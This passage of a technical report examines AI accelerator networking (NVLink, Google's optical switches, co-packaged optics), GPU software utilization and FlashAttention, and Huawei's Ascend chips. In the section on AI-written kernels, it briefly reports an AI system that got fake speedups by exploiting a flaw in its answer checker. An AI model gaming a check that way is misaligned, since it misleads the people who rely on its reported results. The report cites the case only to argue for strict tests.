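| Share of time spent on arithmetic, between racks | 34% | 6% |

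Real losses are smaller, because software can do other arithmetic during the exchange. But shorter number formats make links more important, since they speed up the arithmetic but leave the partial sums the same size. Nvidia's switches can also add the partial sums. Each GPU then sends its partial sums only once, which cuts the exchange within the rack to 22 microseconds.

The links within the rack form the scale-up network, which lets a group of accelerators work almost like a single accelerator. The network between racks, called the scale-out network, is slower but can connect hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Developers usually keep tensor parallelism inside the scale-up network and use the other two methods between racks.

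### A link for supercomputers

GPUs used to communicate through PCI Express, the standard connection for plug-in cards in PCs. In March 2014, NVIDIA (2014) announced a replacement called NVLink, developed with IBM, that would let GPUs and CPUs share data five to 12 times as fast. The announcement listed machine learning among the uses but focused mainly on supercomputers that could do 10¹⁸ operations per second.

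*CORAL Signals New Dawn for Exascale Ambitions* (Hemsoth, 2014) reports that in November 2014 the US Department of Energy committed $325 million to new supercomputers and another $100 million to technology for even larger ones. The two machines, Summit and Sierra, would combine IBM processors with Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia's *What Is NVLink?* (Gupta) called NVLink the backbone of both. Oak Ridge National Laboratory wanted fewer, more powerful computers with more shared memory, which are easier to program. Lawrence Livermore needed Sierra for nuclear weapons simulations. Nvidia and IBM had announced NVLink eight months before the order, so the government probably didn't start the project, but such a large sale made it much less risky.

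### From eight GPUs to a rack

NVLink first appeared on the P100 in 2016. The table combines figures from NVIDIA with one for the A100 from the supercomputing engineer Lockwood.

| Year | GPU | GPUs in a typical group | NVLink bandwidth per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | P100 | 8 | 160 GB/s |
| 2018 | V100, with switches | 8 | 300 GB/s |
| 2020 | A100 | 8 | 600 GB/s |
| 2022 | H100 | 8 | 900 GB/s |
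| 2024 | GB200 | 72 | 1,800 GB/s |
| 2026 | Rubin | 72 | 3,000 GB/s |

Without a switch, a GPU must divide its links among the other GPUs, so in a group of four, each pair gets a third of a GPU's bandwidth. The switches that Nvidia introduced in 2018 let any GPU use all of its bandwidth to communicate with any other. The 72-GPU rack provides the same full bandwidth to mixture-of-experts models spread over dozens of GPUs.

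Link bandwidth has still grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. From the P100 to Rubin, NVLink bandwidth rose 19-fold and 16-bit arithmetic speed rose 190-fold, so Rubin has about a tenth as much link bandwidth per operation as the P100 had.

Nvidia lowered Rubin's published specifications in October 2026, as Amir (2026) reported in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. NVLink bandwidth fell from a planned 3.6 to 3 TB/s per GPU and from 260 to 216 TB/s per rack, according to PCW Plus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*. Memory bandwidth also fell, while peak arithmetic stayed the same. In the eight-GPU example, the slower NVLink lengthens each exchange from 32 to 38 microseconds.

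Nvidia's next rack design, Kyber, would hold 144 Rubin Ultra GPUs. In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that problems with a large circuit board inside the rack had delayed Kyber to 2028, and that Nvidia had dropped a stopgap design after customers objected (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). Nvidia denied the delay (Tu, 2026, *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*).

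### Google's mirrors and the open standards

Google connects far more chips in one scale-up network. Each TPU has direct links to its neighbors in a three-dimensional grid, with copper inside each block of 64 chips and optical fiber between blocks. The fibers run to optical circuit switches, in which mirrors steer light from one fiber to another without converting it to an electrical signal. Google can therefore change which blocks are connected or bypass a broken one. The mirrors work at any data rate, but they move too slowly to direct individual packets, so traffic between distant TPUs has to pass through the chips in between.

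Google reported in 2023 that the optical parts made up less than 5 percent of the cost and less than 3 percent of the power of its 4,096-chip TPU v4 system. The 2025 generation, Ironwood, extends to 9,216 chips. Google would have a reason to keep making the mirrors even without AI customers, because it also uses them in the general data-centre network behind its search engine and other products. It credits the redesign of that network with cutting capital costs by about 30 percent.

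AMD, Amazon, Google, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and others have developed UALink, an open alternative to NVLink, to avoid depending on Nvidia. Its first specification, released in April 2025, supports linking up to 1,024 accelerators. AMD's 72-GPU Helios rack sends UALink traffic over Ethernet, the usual data-centre network. AMD announced the rack with 260 TB/s of total bandwidth, a figure Nvidia had also used but has since dropped.

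Nvidia responded by licensing its own technology through NVLink Fusion, a program that lets other companies' processors join an NVLink network. Amazon plans to use it for its Trainium4 AI chip, and Intel agreed in September 2025 to make processors with NVLink, according to IntuitionLabs. So several companies would still know how to build a fast scale-up network if one of them gave up.

### Where copper gives out

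An electrical signal weakens as it travels along a wire, and it weakens faster at higher data rates. At 200 billion bits per second on each wire pair, a plain copper cable reaches only a metre or two. Dally explained that Nvidia packs 72 GPUs into one rack to keep the cables short enough.

Longer links need to carry data as light. The electrical signal is usually converted in a pluggable transceiver, a module that fits into a socket on the front of the switch. To reach the module, the signal crosses the switch's circuit board and several connectors and loses up to 22 decibels, or more than 99 percent of its power, according to NVIDIA's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency*. The module therefore contains a signal processor to reconstruct the data, and NAND Research's *NVIDIA Optics Supply Chain* attributes most of the module's power use to this processor.

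Co-packaged optics moves the conversion into the switch's own package, where an optical engine sits beside the switch chip. Light from an external laser enters the engine through a fibre, a modulator varies the light to encode outgoing data, and detectors turn incoming light back into an electrical signal. The shorter electrical path cuts the loss to about 4 decibels, which leaves 40 percent of the power, and makes the signal processor unnecessary. Nvidia's claim of 63 times better "signal integrity" is the ratio between the losses with and without co-packaged optics.

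NVIDIA says pluggable modules use 30 watts per connection and co-packaged optics as little as 9 watts. The energy per bit is that power divided by the connection's speed, which NAND Research gives as 1.6 trillion bits per second. The copper figure, from NVIDIA's *What Is NVLink?*, is for the H100 generation. The last column shows the power needed to carry all the NVLink traffic in a 72-GPU Blackwell rack at full speed.

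| Link | Energy per bit | Power for one rack |
|---|---|---|
| Copper NVLink | 1.3 pJ | 1.3 kW |
| Co-packaged optics | 5.6 pJ | 5.8 kW |
| Pluggable modules | 18.8 pJ | 19 kW |

The rack draws around 120 kilowatts, so pluggable modules would have increased its power use by about a sixth. Huawei accepts that kind of increase in its optical supernodes, but Nvidia has stayed with copper inside the rack. Even co-packaged optics would use over four times as much energy as copper, so their main benefit inside the rack would be longer reach.

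NVIDIA now gives lower figures for its Ethernet switches, 25 watts and 5 watts per port. If these ports also run at 1.6 trillion bits per second, they use 15.6 and 3.1 picojoules per bit.

### What a cluster saves

The cloud company Lambda was among the first customers. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's First Co-Packaged Optics Switch Lands at Lambda* gives Lambda's figures for power use, which are 7.0 kilowatts for a standard switch and 3.95 for the co-packaged one. That saves 21 watts for each of the switch's 144 ports. NVIDIA's first pair of figures gives the same saving, but Lambda's ports run at 800 billion bits per second, half the speed NAND Research assumed. Either the 30-watt figure refers to slower ports or some of Lambda's saving comes from other parts of the switch, such as its cooling.

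| GPUs in the cluster | Switches | Power saved | Extra GPUs that power could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,368 | 216 | 658 kW | 470 (4.5%) |
| 41,472 | 1,440 | 4,392 kW | 3,137 (7.6%) |

The larger cluster saves more per GPU because it has more switches per GPU. Lambda's last column slightly overstates the gain because it is based on 1.4 kilowatts for each extra GPU, which covers the GPU itself but not its share of processors, switches and cooling. With co-packaged optics, a cluster limited by power can therefore do perhaps 3 to 6 percent more computation, a far smaller gain than matrix units or short number formats provided.

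### Slow progress in 2026

Nvidia first promised its co-packaged InfiniBand switch for 2025, then for early 2026. According to I-Connect007, the market researcher TrendForce reported in July 2026 that Nvidia had begun shipping the Ethernet version to selected partners and that Broadcom was still making limited shipments of its own switch, Bailly. By late November, Nvidia described its Ethernet switch as in full production and named CoreWeave, Lambda, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle as first adopters. Lambda has connected more than 10,000 GPUs in Quebec with Nvidia's co-packaged switches and calls this the first large deployment.

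TrendForce identified three bottlenecks in the supply of co-packaged optics, according to 许's *TrendForce：英伟达、博通CPO交换机展开小量出货*: few suppliers can make optical engines with good yields, factories for optical chips take a long time to build, and the switches compete with AI chips for advanced packaging. After rumors of a multi-year delay, the laser makers Lumentum and Coherent told investors that their programs were on schedule. They expected revenue from links between racks to begin in late 2026 and larger deployments inside racks in 2027 and 2028, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Optics Partners Say Co Packaged Optics Rollout Remains on Track*.

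StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production* argues that reliability may matter more to buyers than power, because one failed link can interrupt a job on thousands of GPUs. Nvidia has variously claimed that co-packaged optics are 10 and 15 times more reliable than pluggable modules. A technician can replace a failed module in minutes, but a failed optical engine is part of the switch. Nvidia reduces this risk by keeping the lasers outside the package, where they are easy to replace, and including four spare engines among the 36 in each package.

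There is less evidence from customers. Broadcom reported in October 2025 that Meta had run Bailly for a million port-hours without a link dropping out. The true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as one every 330,000 port-hours. At that rate, a cluster with 50,000 ports would lose a link about every seven hours. Lambda's cluster could provide much better evidence within a year.

### The cloud companies' first attempt

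Cloud companies wanted co-packaged optics before the AI boom. In 2019 Facebook and Microsoft started a joint effort to write specifications for it, because they expected pluggable modules to use too much power as switches got faster. Intel demonstrated a co-packaged switch in 2020, and Broadcom announced one for the Chinese company Tencent in 2022. The lasers and fibres came from an optical industry that telecom companies had built up decades earlier.

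None of this led to large deployments. Pluggable modules kept up with each new generation of switches, and buyers could get them from many competing suppliers and replace them one at a time. For an ordinary data centre, the power saving probably didn't justify giving up those advantages. The saving matters more in AI clusters, which need many more optical links per processor and often can't get more electricity. DIGITIMES's *What Nvidia and Broadcom's CPO bets reveal* (2026) forecasts that the market will grow 142 percent a year from 2026 to 2030, or about 34-fold, and cites larger AI clusters as a main reason.

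### What cloud networks and supercomputers would pay for

Even without AI demand, ordinary cloud networking could support steady progress in the links between racks. Broadcom's fastest switch chip went from 3.2 trillion bits per second in 2014 to 25.6 trillion in 2019, or about 50 percent a year, when cloud companies were the main customers. From 2019 to 2025, as AI demand rose, speed grew fourfold, or about 26 percent a year. Each doubling has become harder, so the earlier rate wouldn't return. Cloud companies would probably stay with pluggable modules, as they did after 2019, until those stopped improving, and co-packaged optics could arrive years later than now planned.

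The scale-up network depends more on AI demand. Summit, the world's fastest supercomputer when it opened in 2018, had 27,648 GPUs. According to Nvidia, a single AI data centre planned in Japan will have 27,500 Rubin GPUs. Laboratories order a machine like Summit only every few years, and those orders could pay for occasional new versions of NVLink but hardly for the yearly ones that Nvidia now plans. One possible customer is Japan's next national supercomputer, FugakuNEXT, which may use NVLink to connect Fujitsu processors to Nvidia GPUs.

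Scientists also need fewer linked GPUs. Nvidia sells a version of Rubin with four for simulations, and few customers outside AI have a program that needs 72. If AI spending collapsed, Nvidia would have little reason to finish a 144-GPU rack or put optics inside it. Counterpoint Research's *From Blackwell to Feynman* (2026) reports that Nvidia plans to use the same optical hardware in its InfiniBand, Ethernet and NVLink switches to reduce manufacturing costs. Losing the NVLink orders would therefore also raise the price of the optical switches between racks for the cloud companies that still wanted them.

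## Software that gets more from the same chips

Software determines how much of a chip's peak speed a program reaches, so better software can speed up chips that customers already own. There is usually much room for improvement. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a 501-billion-parameter language model on Nvidia's B300 at 21 percent of the chip's BF16 peak, or 18 percent counting restarts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 40 percent of peak as a rule of thumb for a good training run.

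### Where the time goes

In *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026) ran four language models on an H100 and read the chip's performance counters. A chatbot first processes the whole prompt at once, then generates the reply one token at a time.

| | Reading a prompt | Generating replies for 1 to 8 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic throughput, share of peak | 92% | 7.9% |
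| Memory waits, share of all stalls | 19–36% | 70–84% |
| Launch overhead, share of running time | 1.3% | 30% |

Even 7.9 percent overstates the useful work during generation. The H100's matrix units process at least 64 rows at a time, and each conversation fills only one, so the chip pads the rest with zeros. For one multiplication in a small Llama model, the useful arithmetic was 0.11 percent of the peak. A better kernel could help only a little, because memory is the bottleneck and already runs at about 64 percent of its peak bandwidth. Serving more conversations at once helps much more. With 32 conversations instead of one, a 14-billion-parameter model's time per token fell from 10.1 to 2.4 milliseconds.

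Launch overhead is the time a server's CPU takes to start each kernel on the GPU. Siavashi and colleagues assumed 5 microseconds per launch, so their 30 percent figure is only a rough estimate. Programmers can reduce the overhead by merging kernels or by recording a sequence of launches and replaying it.

Some of the chip also sits idle because the work doesn't divide evenly. The H100 has 132 processor blocks, but Nvidia's library splits one of the Llama model's multiplications into 96 pieces, which leaves 36 blocks idle. Siavashi and colleagues found 59 ways the library could split this multiplication, and none produced a multiple of 132 pieces.

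Training on many chips adds communication overhead, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts at 10 to 15 percent on 64 GPUs, with another 15 to 25 percent lost when GPUs in a pipeline wait for each other. *MLSYSIM* (2026), which models such systems instead of measuring them, gives a much lower figure for one kind of communication. It estimates that on 512 H100s, exchanging the weight updates of a 70-billion-parameter model takes 689 milliseconds per 8.3-second step but delays the run by only 103 milliseconds, or 1.2 percent. This assumes that software overlaps 85 percent of the exchange with arithmetic. Without any overlap, the delay would be about 8 percent.

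### What standard attention writes to memory

FlashAttention is the best-documented case of software recovering lost speed. It is a kernel for attention, the step that relates each token to the others.

A standard program does this in three stages. First, it computes a score for every pair of tokens and writes the scores to HBM. Next, it reads them back to compute the softmax and writes out the resulting proportions. Finally, it reads the proportions to compute the averages. The number of scores grows with the square of the text's length. For a batch of 64 texts of 1,024 tokens, a GPT-2 layer with 16 attention heads (parallel copies of the calculation) produces about 1.1 billion scores. At two bytes each, they take up 2.1 GB, 16 times as much as any of the layer's three inputs.

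*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu et al., 2022) avoids writing the scores to HBM. Its kernel uses a technique called tiling, in which it loads a small block of the inputs into the fast memory on the processor, does all three stages there, and moves on to the next block. Softmax is difficult to compute this way because it divides by a sum over every score in a row, and the kernel holds only one block at a time. Softmax also needs the row's largest score, which it subtracts before taking exponentials so that large scores don't overflow the number format.

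The solution is a running softmax, which keeps the largest score so far, the sum of the weights and the weighted total, and rescales the last two whenever a larger score appears. Here is an invented row of four scores, using powers of 2 instead of *e* to keep the numbers simple:

| | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 1 and 3 | 5 and 2 |
| Values to average | 10 and 20 | 30 and 40 |
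| Largest score so far | 3 | 5 |
| Weights, 2^(score − largest) | 0.25 and 1 | 1 and 0.125 |
| Sum of weights | 1.25 | 1.25 × 0.25 + 1.125 = 1.4375 |
| Weighted total | 22.5 | 22.5 × 0.25 + 35 = 40.625 |

When the largest score rises from 3 to 5, the kernel multiplies the old sum and total by 2^(3 − 5), or 0.25. The answer is 40.625 ÷ 1.4375, or about 28.26, the same result as an ordinary softmax over all four scores.

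Training also needs the scores in the backward pass. FlashAttention computes them again instead of storing them, so it does more arithmetic than the standard method but still finishes much sooner. Dao and colleagues measured both passes on an A100:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Operations, in billions | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Data moved to and from HBM | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Time | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

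FlashAttention also proved that no exact attention method can asymptotically reduce memory traffic any further for every size of on-chip memory, so later versions had to improve performance in other ways.

### Rewriting the kernel for each new chip

The first version of FlashAttention reached only 25 to 40 percent of the A100's peak speed, while plain matrix multiplication reached 80 to 90 percent, according to *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023). An operation outside the A100's matrix units takes 16 times as long as one inside them, so Dao removed some of the rescaling. The second version also spreads long texts over more processor blocks, and it reached 50 to 73 percent of peak speed.

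FlashAttention-2 reached only 35 percent of the H100's peak throughput. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) raised this to as much as 75 percent, partly by having the matrix units work on one block while other circuits compute the softmax of another.

Blackwell then doubled the speed of the matrix units but not of the circuits that compute exponentials. In the B200, each processor block does 8,192 matrix operations and 16 exponentials per clock cycle. For a typical tile of 256 by 128 scores, the multiplications and the exponentials each take 2,048 cycles, so the kernel slows down if they do not fully overlap. The older kernel also could not run unchanged on Blackwell, which does not support Hopper's matrix instructions.

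*FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) computes 10 to 25 percent of the exponentials with a polynomial, using the chip's ordinary arithmetic circuits instead of the dedicated ones. The polynomial is slightly less exact, but rounding to BF16 removes nearly all the difference. *FlashAttention-4* also skips the rescaling step unless a new score would change the weights by more than a factor of 256.

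In September 2026, Stashuk, Yu and Shah removed the rescaling altogether by subtracting a fixed number instead of the largest score (*Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*).

| Kernel | GPU | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention (2022) | A100 | 25–40% |
| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | A100 | 50–73% |
| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | H100 | 35% |
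| FlashAttention-3 (2024) | H100 | up to 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 (March 2026) | B200 | up to 71% |
| Stashuk and colleagues (September 2026) | B200 | up to 79% |

The last figure comes from dividing their best speed, 1,787 TFLOP/s, by the B200's peak of 2,250. The new kernel was less accurate than FlashAttention-4, with up to six times as much error in one of the gradients. The speed figure is also for attention in which every token can use every other token. Most language models only let a token use earlier ones, and on that kind of attention the new kernel's forward pass was 1.5 percent slower than FlashAttention-4's.

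Performance is even lower on short texts. In tests by Stashuk and colleagues, FlashAttention-4 reached 32 percent of the peak with 1,024 tokens and the same restriction. The "up to" figures in the table are therefore a poor guide to what an average program gets.

### Benchmark gains on unchanged hardware

MLPerf, an industry benchmark, shows the combined effect of such work on a whole program. Its training tests fix the model and the accuracy it must reach, so most of the improvement on a given chip comes from software. Dally's 2023 slides give a speedup of up to 2.5 times on the A100 in two and a half years. That is 44 percent a year, about as fast as 16-bit speed per dollar grew across Nvidia's GPUs. But this is Nvidia's own figure for the best of eight tests, measured from the chip's first submission, when its software was least mature. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) quotes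 a similar estimate from the research firm Alpine Macro, that software could make the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at first.

Software has also improved the performance of newer chips. In April 2025 Nvidia reported that the H100's throughput on MLPerf's Llama 2 70B test had risen 1.5-fold in a year. That October, it reported that the B200's cost per token for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had fallen to a fifth in two months on InferenceMAX, SemiAnalysis's open benchmark. Part of this gain came from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. This changes the work the chip does, so the fivefold gain does not mean that its kernels became five times as fast.

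Shorter number formats can also make software gains look larger than they are. FlashAttention-3 runs at 740 TFLOP/s in 16 bits and almost 1,200 in FP8, but the extra 60 percent depends on circuits that were in the H100 from the start. According to *Attn-QAT* (2026), switching from BF16 to FP4 on the B200 speeds up attention far less than the fourfold speedup of the matrix units, because computing the exponentials takes as long as before. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) reports up to 3,159 TFLOP/s on a B300, less than a quarter of that chip's 4-bit peak.

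A utilization figure depends on which peak speed it is measured against. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) divides the speed of an FP4 training run by the chip's BF16 peak and notes that the result measures effective throughput. A run that scores 40 percent this way may be using a much smaller share of the chip's FP4 capacity.

### Compilers and kernels written by AI

Few developers write kernels by hand. Compilers such as Google's XLA generate them from ordinary model code. One of their most useful optimizations is fusion, which merges neighboring steps so that intermediate results stay on the chip. FlashAttention required more than fusion, because someone first had to rewrite the softmax so that it could run in blocks.

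Triton, which Philippe Tillet and colleagues introduced in 2019, lets a programmer describe the work block by block while the compiler handles most of the details of the chip. Code written this way can be slower. On the B200, FlashAttention-4 is up to 2.7 times as fast as a Triton version. But Stashuk and colleagues wrote their faster kernel in an extension of Triton that gives more control over the hardware, so the gap seems to come mostly from the limited control in standard Triton.

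Writing kernels suits AI systems well because a computer can check both the answer and the speed. In early 2025, the best models matched the speed of standard PyTorch code on fewer than 20 percent of the tasks in KernelBench, a set of 250 kernel-writing tasks from Stanford researchers. A few months later, Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had sped up a matrix kernel used in Gemini's training by 23 percent. This cut Gemini's training time by only 1 percent, which implies that the kernel had accounted for about 5 percent of the total.

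The tests have to be strict. Early in 2025 the company Sakana AI announced speedups of 10 to 100 times, then found that its system had exploited a flaw in the code that checked the answers.

Models have improved a lot since then. The evaluator METR reported in November 2026 that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimization tasks. Projects such as *CAKE* (2026) now combine AI agents with a compiler to develop kernels. If agents can do most of this work, the software for a new chip should mature in months instead of years, and specialists will be less of a bottleneck.

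### How much speed is left

Software cannot push a program past the chip's peak, so for a fixed calculation in a fixed number format:

largest possible speedup = 1 ÷ utilization

A program running at 40 percent of a chip's peak speed can become at most 2.5 times as fast. Reflection AI's training run, at 21 percent of the BF16 peak, could become at most 4.8 times as fast. The practical limits are probably closer to 2 and 4 times, since even large matrix multiplications reach only 80 to 85 percent of the claimed peak on Nvidia's chips.

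Software can speed up a workload only until it fully uses the chip's scarcest resource. A chatbot serving a few conversations uses 64 percent of the H100's memory bandwidth and 7.9 percent of its arithmetic capacity. Unless the server handles more conversations at once, better kernels could speed up the chatbot's matrix multiplications by at most about 1.6 times, even though the arithmetic capacity alone would allow a 13-fold gain.

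Some kernels have almost reached their limit. In one test by Stashuk and colleagues, the matrix units were busy for 2,048 of every 2,125 clock cycles, which leaves at most 3.7 percent to gain at the same clock speed.

Changing the calculation avoids this limit. A smaller model that gives equally good answers gets more from the same chip without raising utilization. Lu expects improvements in software and model design to keep raising the useful output of fixed hardware between redesigns, but supports this with a theoretical model, not measurements.

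When a new chip comes out, programmers need time to learn to use it fully. The H100 came out in 2022, but FlashAttention-3, which roughly doubled the speed of attention on it, appeared only in July 2024. If new designs stopped arriving, programmers would probably catch up with the existing ones within a few years, and this source of gains would then mostly run out. During a pause in AI development, software tuning would therefore multiply performance once by perhaps 2 to 4, on top of any hardware trend, and by less for programs that already run well.

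### Who writes the software

Kernel work needs very little capital, because a programmer can develop and test an attention kernel on one GPU. Many of the results are open source, so other groups can start from them without asking a chipmaker's permission. *Attn-QAT* extended FlashAttention-4 to 4-bit numbers, and Yandex's research group then built on that code to make the faster training kernels in *FLAMIA* (2026).

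Companies that depend on AI spending still pay many of the people involved. Dao wrote FlashAttention-2 alone while at Princeton and Stanford. FlashAttention-4 has six authors, who work at Princeton, Georgia Tech, Meta, Nvidia, Together AI and Colfax Research, some for two employers. Some of the software is also closed. Stashuk and colleagues had not released their code when they wrote their draft, and Nvidia does not disclose how its main matrix library chooses kernels. Even FlashAttention-4 relies on an Nvidia compiler to produce the final machine code. If Nvidia cut its software staff, outsiders could keep improving the open kernels but could do little about faults in the closed tools those kernels depend on.

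The effect of a fall in chip orders on software optimization would depend on its cause. If AI companies still had plenty of customers but could not buy more chips, a 20 percent faster kernel would be worth as much as 20 percent more chips, and they would have strong reason to hire people to write it. If the customers disappeared, many chips would sit idle and extra speed would be worth little. Universities and hobbyists would probably continue optimizing at a slower pace, using cheap second-hand GPUs and AI agents.

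## Huawei's Ascend chips and design on older process nodes

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, has to build AI chips without the newest transistors. Its Ascend line is therefore a test of how much packaging, links between chips, number formats and software can improve performance. One of its systems has higher peak 16-bit throughput than Nvidia's 72-GPU rack, but uses many more chips and much more electricity.

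### What export controls block

The finest chip patterns need lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and export controls keep those machines out of China. Chinese manufacturers can still reach about 7 nm with older machines by exposing each layer several times, but the extra steps add cost and defects. According to *Defying Moore*, a study in *Communications of the ACM*, the US controls also cover design software for 7 nm chips and access to foreign 7 nm factories.

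TSMC made the first Ascend 910, released in 2019, on a 7 nm process. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes the later 910B and 910C, also at about 7 nm, although the teardown company TechInsights found TSMC dies in some 910C chips in 2025. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a 4 nm process. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said he expected mainland China to lag in process nodes for a long time and that Huawei would compete by building large linked systems instead.

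### The 910C and CloudMatrix 384

The 910B has one computing die. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the 910C, which has two computing dies and eight memory stacks in one package. The 910C handles 16-bit numbers and 8-bit integers but has no FP8 circuits. The paper's efficiency figures imply a 16-bit peak of about 750 TFLOP/s, or 375 per die. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip from 2020, reaches 312 with one die, so Huawei's design is at least competitive with what Nvidia achieved on a similar node.

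Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which the company calls a supernode, joins 384 Ascend chips in one scale-up network. It fills 16 racks, 12 for the chips and four for switches, with optical links between them. Bandwidth between chips is less than 3 percent lower across servers than within one.

Zuo and colleagues at Huawei and the cloud company SiliconFlow tested 256 Ascend chips on DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. They compared the results with published figures for Nvidia's H100 and for the H800, a version with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for China.

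| Tokens per second, per chip | Reading prompts | Generating replies |
|---|---|---|
| 910C | 5,655 | 1,943 |
| H100, with the open-source program SGLang | 6,288 | 2,172 |
| H800, DeepSeek's live service | 4,026 | 1,850 |
| H800, DeepSeek's own test | 7,839 | 2,325 |

The 910C was about 10 percent slower than the H100 at both reading prompts and generating text. The paper's headline figure of 6,688 tokens per second for reading prompts is a projection that assumes a perfectly even division of work. The generation figures for both chips assume that 70 percent of the tokens drafted by speculative decoding are correct.

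Huawei prefers to compare chips by tokens per unit of peak arithmetic speed, which puts the 910C 17 or 18 percent ahead of the H100. That measure favors a chip with slower arithmetic, because generating replies depends mostly on memory bandwidth, and the 910C's memory is almost as fast as the H100's.

The evidence for the links is stronger. Gathering results from experts spread over 256 dies took 149 microseconds, compared with 360 on 256 H800s. Sending tokens to the experts took 152 microseconds, compared with 194 on the H800s, though the bandwidth per die fell by a quarter as the group grew from 8 to 256 dies. On 16 benchmarks, the model scored about as well with 8-bit integers as DeepSeek's own service did, so the lack of FP8 did little harm.

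### Against Nvidia's 72-GPU rack

Xu puts CloudMatrix's peak performance at up to 300 PFLOP/s (300,000 TFLOP/s). SemiAnalysis estimated the power use of CloudMatrix and Nvidia's GB200 rack in 2025, and the Financial Times reported a price of about $8 million for CloudMatrix. Epoch AI's figures imply a price of about $37,000 per GB200, or $2.7 million for the 72 in Nvidia's rack, so $3 million is a reasonable estimate for the complete system.

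| | CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 rack | Huawei ÷ Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit peak | 300 PFLOP/s | 180 PFLOP/s | 1.7 |
| 16-bit peak per chip | 780 TFLOP/s | 2,500 TFLOP/s | 0.3 |
| Power | 560 kW | 145 kW | 3.9 |
| Energy per operation | 1.9 pJ | 0.8 pJ | 2.3 |
| Price | $8 million | $3 million | 2.7 |
| FLOP/s per dollar | 38 billion | 60 billion | 0.6 |

Huawei's CloudMatrix leads Nvidia's rack in total speed only because it has more chips. The lead disappears for buyers who can use 4-bit numbers, because Nvidia's rack then reaches 720 PFLOP/s, while CloudMatrix peaks at about 580 with 8-bit integers.

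Transistors probably explain most of the gap per chip. According to *Defying Moore*, going from 7 nm to 5 nm fits 1.8 times as many transistors into the same area and makes them 1.45 times as fast. Blackwell's process is a refinement of 5 nm, so the node could account for a factor of about 2.6 out of the 3.2-fold gap. The node explains less of the 2.3-fold energy gap, because the same step cuts power by a factor of only 1.4. The rest must come from things like the optical links and chip design.

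However, Chinese companies could not legally buy the GB200 rack. Their main alternative from Nvidia was the H20, a deliberately slowed chip that Epoch AI rates at about a third of the H100's performance per dollar, or roughly 12 billion FLOP/s per dollar. CloudMatrix was therefore a good deal for anyone who needed arithmetic more than memory bandwidth.

### The Ascend 950 and its successors

In September 2025, Xu announced three new generations and promised to double computing power with each yearly release. The figures below show peak computing power per chip. The 910C figure is calculated from the CloudMatrix paper.

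| Chip | Release | 8-bit, PFLOP/s | 4-bit, PFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | in use by 2025 | 1.5 (integers) | none |
| Ascend 950 | 2026 | 1 | 2 |
| Ascend 960 | 2027 | 2 | 4 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 4 | 8 |
| Nvidia GB200, for comparison | 2024 | 5 | 10 |

The 950 is slower than the 910C in 8-bit arithmetic. Its improvements are in 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats, including Huawei's own HiF8, and in links that are 2.5 times as fast. The 960 will add HiF4, a 4-bit Huawei format that Xu said would be more precise than rival formats. Even the 970 would not match the GB200, which is four years older.

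Huawei has also developed its own high-bandwidth memory. The 950PR chip, designed for processing prompts, uses a cheaper, slower type. The 950DT, designed for training and generating replies, has 144 GB of memory with 4 TB/s of bandwidth, half the capacity and half the bandwidth of Nvidia's B300.

Huawei planned supernodes of 8,192 Ascend 950 chips in 160 cabinets. Xu claimed that such a system would have 56.8 times as many processors as Nvidia's next rack and 6.7 times the computing power. By those figures, each Huawei chip has less than an eighth of the computing power of each Nvidia processor. Nvidia was then counting each die as a processor, and its packages contain two dies, so the gap per package is about 17-fold.

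Huawei has since moved its schedule forward, but the systems it has shown so far are smaller than planned. In July 2026 it exhibited a 950 supernode with 1,024 chips, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. In September Huawei brought the first 960 chip forward by three quarters, to early 2027. The Chinese outlet DoNews also reported plans for a 980 in 2029 (杨 (2026), in *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*). The new 960 supernode has up to 4,096 chips, compared with 15,488 in the 2025 plan.

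That supernode uses near-packaged optics, which place the optical converters on the circuit board beside the chip package instead of inside it. A Huawei press release, newswit's *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026), claims that 5,500 of these units replace 48,000 pluggable modules and save over 550 kilowatts. The saving is about 134 watts per AI chip, which is useful because Huawei's systems depend so heavily on links.

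Huawei also claims a large benefit from the size of its supernodes. In its simulation, a 100,000-chip cluster built from 4,096-chip supernodes achieved 2.75 times the utilization of one built from eight-chip servers. Faster communication alone could explain that gain only if the cluster of eight-chip servers spent at least 64 percent of its time waiting for data. DoNews puts the share only at more than 40 percent, and eliminating a 40 percent wait would raise utilization just 1.67-fold.

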